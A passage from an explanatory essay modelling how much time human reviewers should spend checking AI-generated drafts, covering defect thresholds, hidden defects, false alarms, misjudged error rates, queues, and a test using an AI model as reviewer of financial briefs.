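| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
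| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the reviewer saves 17 minutes per draft, but the same number of defects escape. The reviewer stops when the remaining risk of a defect reaches 0.85%, because the point at which another minute of checking stops being worthwhile depends only on k, R and c. A draft that starts with less risk reaches that point sooner. Escaped defects become rarer only once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, when the best choice is not to check at all.

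The share of defects found also falls, from 97% to 15%, without the reviewer becoming careless or trusting the AI too much. A reviewer who finds only a small share of the defects in a good model's work may therefore be using their time sensibly.

Making the work easier to check reduces both checking time and the number of errors reviewers miss. If links to sources cut k from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold would halve to 0.42%, and the best checking time at a 10% error rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

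### Several defects, hidden defects and false alarms

Lijo's model allows only one defect per draft, while Biro and colleagues found an average of almost three errors per draft in their test of AI scribes. This assumption matters less than it seems. In earlier work on software testing, Goel and Okumoto worked out when to release a program that may contain many faults. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) summarises their approach, which weighs the cost of further testing against the extra cost of fixing a fault after release.

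The same reasoning applies to drafts if reviewers find each defect independently and each defect has its own later cost. Drafts that average three defects would each need about 29 minutes of checking, after which an average of 0.0085 defects per draft would remain. The result changes if defects affect one another, for instance if one wrong assumption makes a whole report useless.

The assumption that reviewers find defects at a steady rate is more doubtful, because they usually find the easy ones first. Lijo tried two other detection patterns, and in both, the number of missed defects no longer stayed constant as the AI improved.

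A particular reviewer may never find some defects, however long they read. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, 41% of participants missed a security flaw even after a warning. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) allows for this with a minimum error rate that no amount of review can remove, but its rule for how long to check omits that rate.

Adding defects that the reviewer cannot find to Lijo's model reverses its most surprising result. If a fifth of defects are of this kind, then at a 30% error rate 6% of drafts contain one, and another 0.85% still contain a defect that further checking could have found, for a total of about 6.8%. The total falls to 2.8% at a 10% error rate and to 1.4% at 3%. Better AI would then reduce escaped defects as well as save time, and it would be the only way for careful reviewers to avoid the hidden ones.

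The model also leaves out false alarms. If c is 600 and R is 10, a five-minute review that catches 49% of wrong assertions, as in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, is worthwhile when more than 1.7% of assertions are wrong. If the false alarm rate were 26%, as in the experiment, and each false alarm took ten minutes to deal with, the threshold would rise to 2.6%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for organisations that require a standard review of fixed length. Review is worthwhile if it would reduce the error rate by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. For example, if a review takes 20 minutes and an error causes a loss of 600 minutes, review must reduce the error rate by more than 3.3 percentage points. If errors would remain in 2% of items after review, it is worthwhile when more than 5.3% of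 items are wrong beforehand.

### Reviewers who don't know the error rate

We calculated the best checking time by assuming that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that 30% of drafts contain a defect but the reviewer believes that only 3% do. With the other values unchanged, the reviewer checks each draft for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs, but the extra defects add about 46 minutes per draft later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

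Being too suspicious wastes much less time than being too trusting. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is spends extra time checking but catches more defects, for a net loss of only 7 minutes per draft. When the error rate is uncertain and missed defects waste this much time, it is better to check somewhat too much than too little.

The only way to learn the error rate is to audit drafts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 117 hours, and a new model or a different kind of task would need a new audit. An office that produces thousands of similar documents might recover that time by reviewing fewer of them afterwards, but a person who uses AI for many different tasks probably wouldn't.

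### When someone else pays for the defect

Lijo's reviewer counts all the time lost to an escaped defect, even when someone else loses it. Real reviewers may count only their own time. If a defect takes 600 minutes to deal with in total but the reviewer expects to spend only 60 of them, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 5/50, or 10%. A reviewer could then correctly estimate that 9% of drafts are wrong and still have no reason to check them.

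In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker decides whether to do the job by hand, use AI and check the result, or use AI without checking, while the employer has more to lose from errors. A small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can make the worker switch completely between these options. As in Dell'Acqua's model, better AI can therefore make the finished work worse. Someone who is bad at checking may do the job by hand while the AI is poor, then start sending its output unchecked once the AI improves, even though it still makes more errors than they would. In the model, rewarding workers for checking makes this less likely if the employer can observe the checking.

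Firms in Catalini and colleagues' model profit from unchecked work partly for the same reason, since other people bear some of the losses.

A backlog can also make checking less worthwhile. Every minute spent on one draft delays the others, so Bartolucci and Vivo add the cost of that delay to the cost of the reviewer's time. In one of their examples, reviewers check less as risky drafts become more common, because the queue grows and the minimum risk at which they check a draft rises from 11% to 33%.

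Even when AI reduces the average work per task, waiting times can rise. In another of their examples, human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51, but a few errors get past review and later need long repairs, which delay the other tasks in the queue. Tasks wait longer on average than without AI, unless the team was already busy at least about 76% of the time.

The number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each can't exceed the hours that reviewers have (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). A reviewer with 30 hours a week can spend 20 minutes on each of 90 drafts. With 180 drafts, the reviewer can check half of them for 20 minutes each or all of them for ten. If k is 5 minutes, checking half would miss 51% of the defects, while checking all of them for ten minutes would miss 14%. Shortening reviews is therefore better than skipping some when reviewers can't tell which drafts are risky, as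 long as the shorter reviews still find defects at the rate the model assumes.

### Lijo's test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure, and could look up any of nine figures in the original filings. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

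When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none, and it switched from none to all at an error rate between 2% and 5%. When Lijo told it that 3% of briefs were wrong but 30% actually were, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when Lijo gave it the true rate.

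These results show that an AI reviewer can act on the costs given in its instructions. They are weak evidence about people, who have to estimate the costs themselves and may get tired or bored. The experiment also couldn't test whether escaped defects stay constant as AI improves, because a full check of the brief took nine lookups and exposed every planted error. Most documents and programs have no complete list of things to check.

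The closest evidence from people is Dell'Acqua's experiment, where a more accurate system saved recruiters time but didn't make their decisions more accurate. This fits the prediction, but the recruiters also overruled correct recommendations, which can't happen in Lijo's model.
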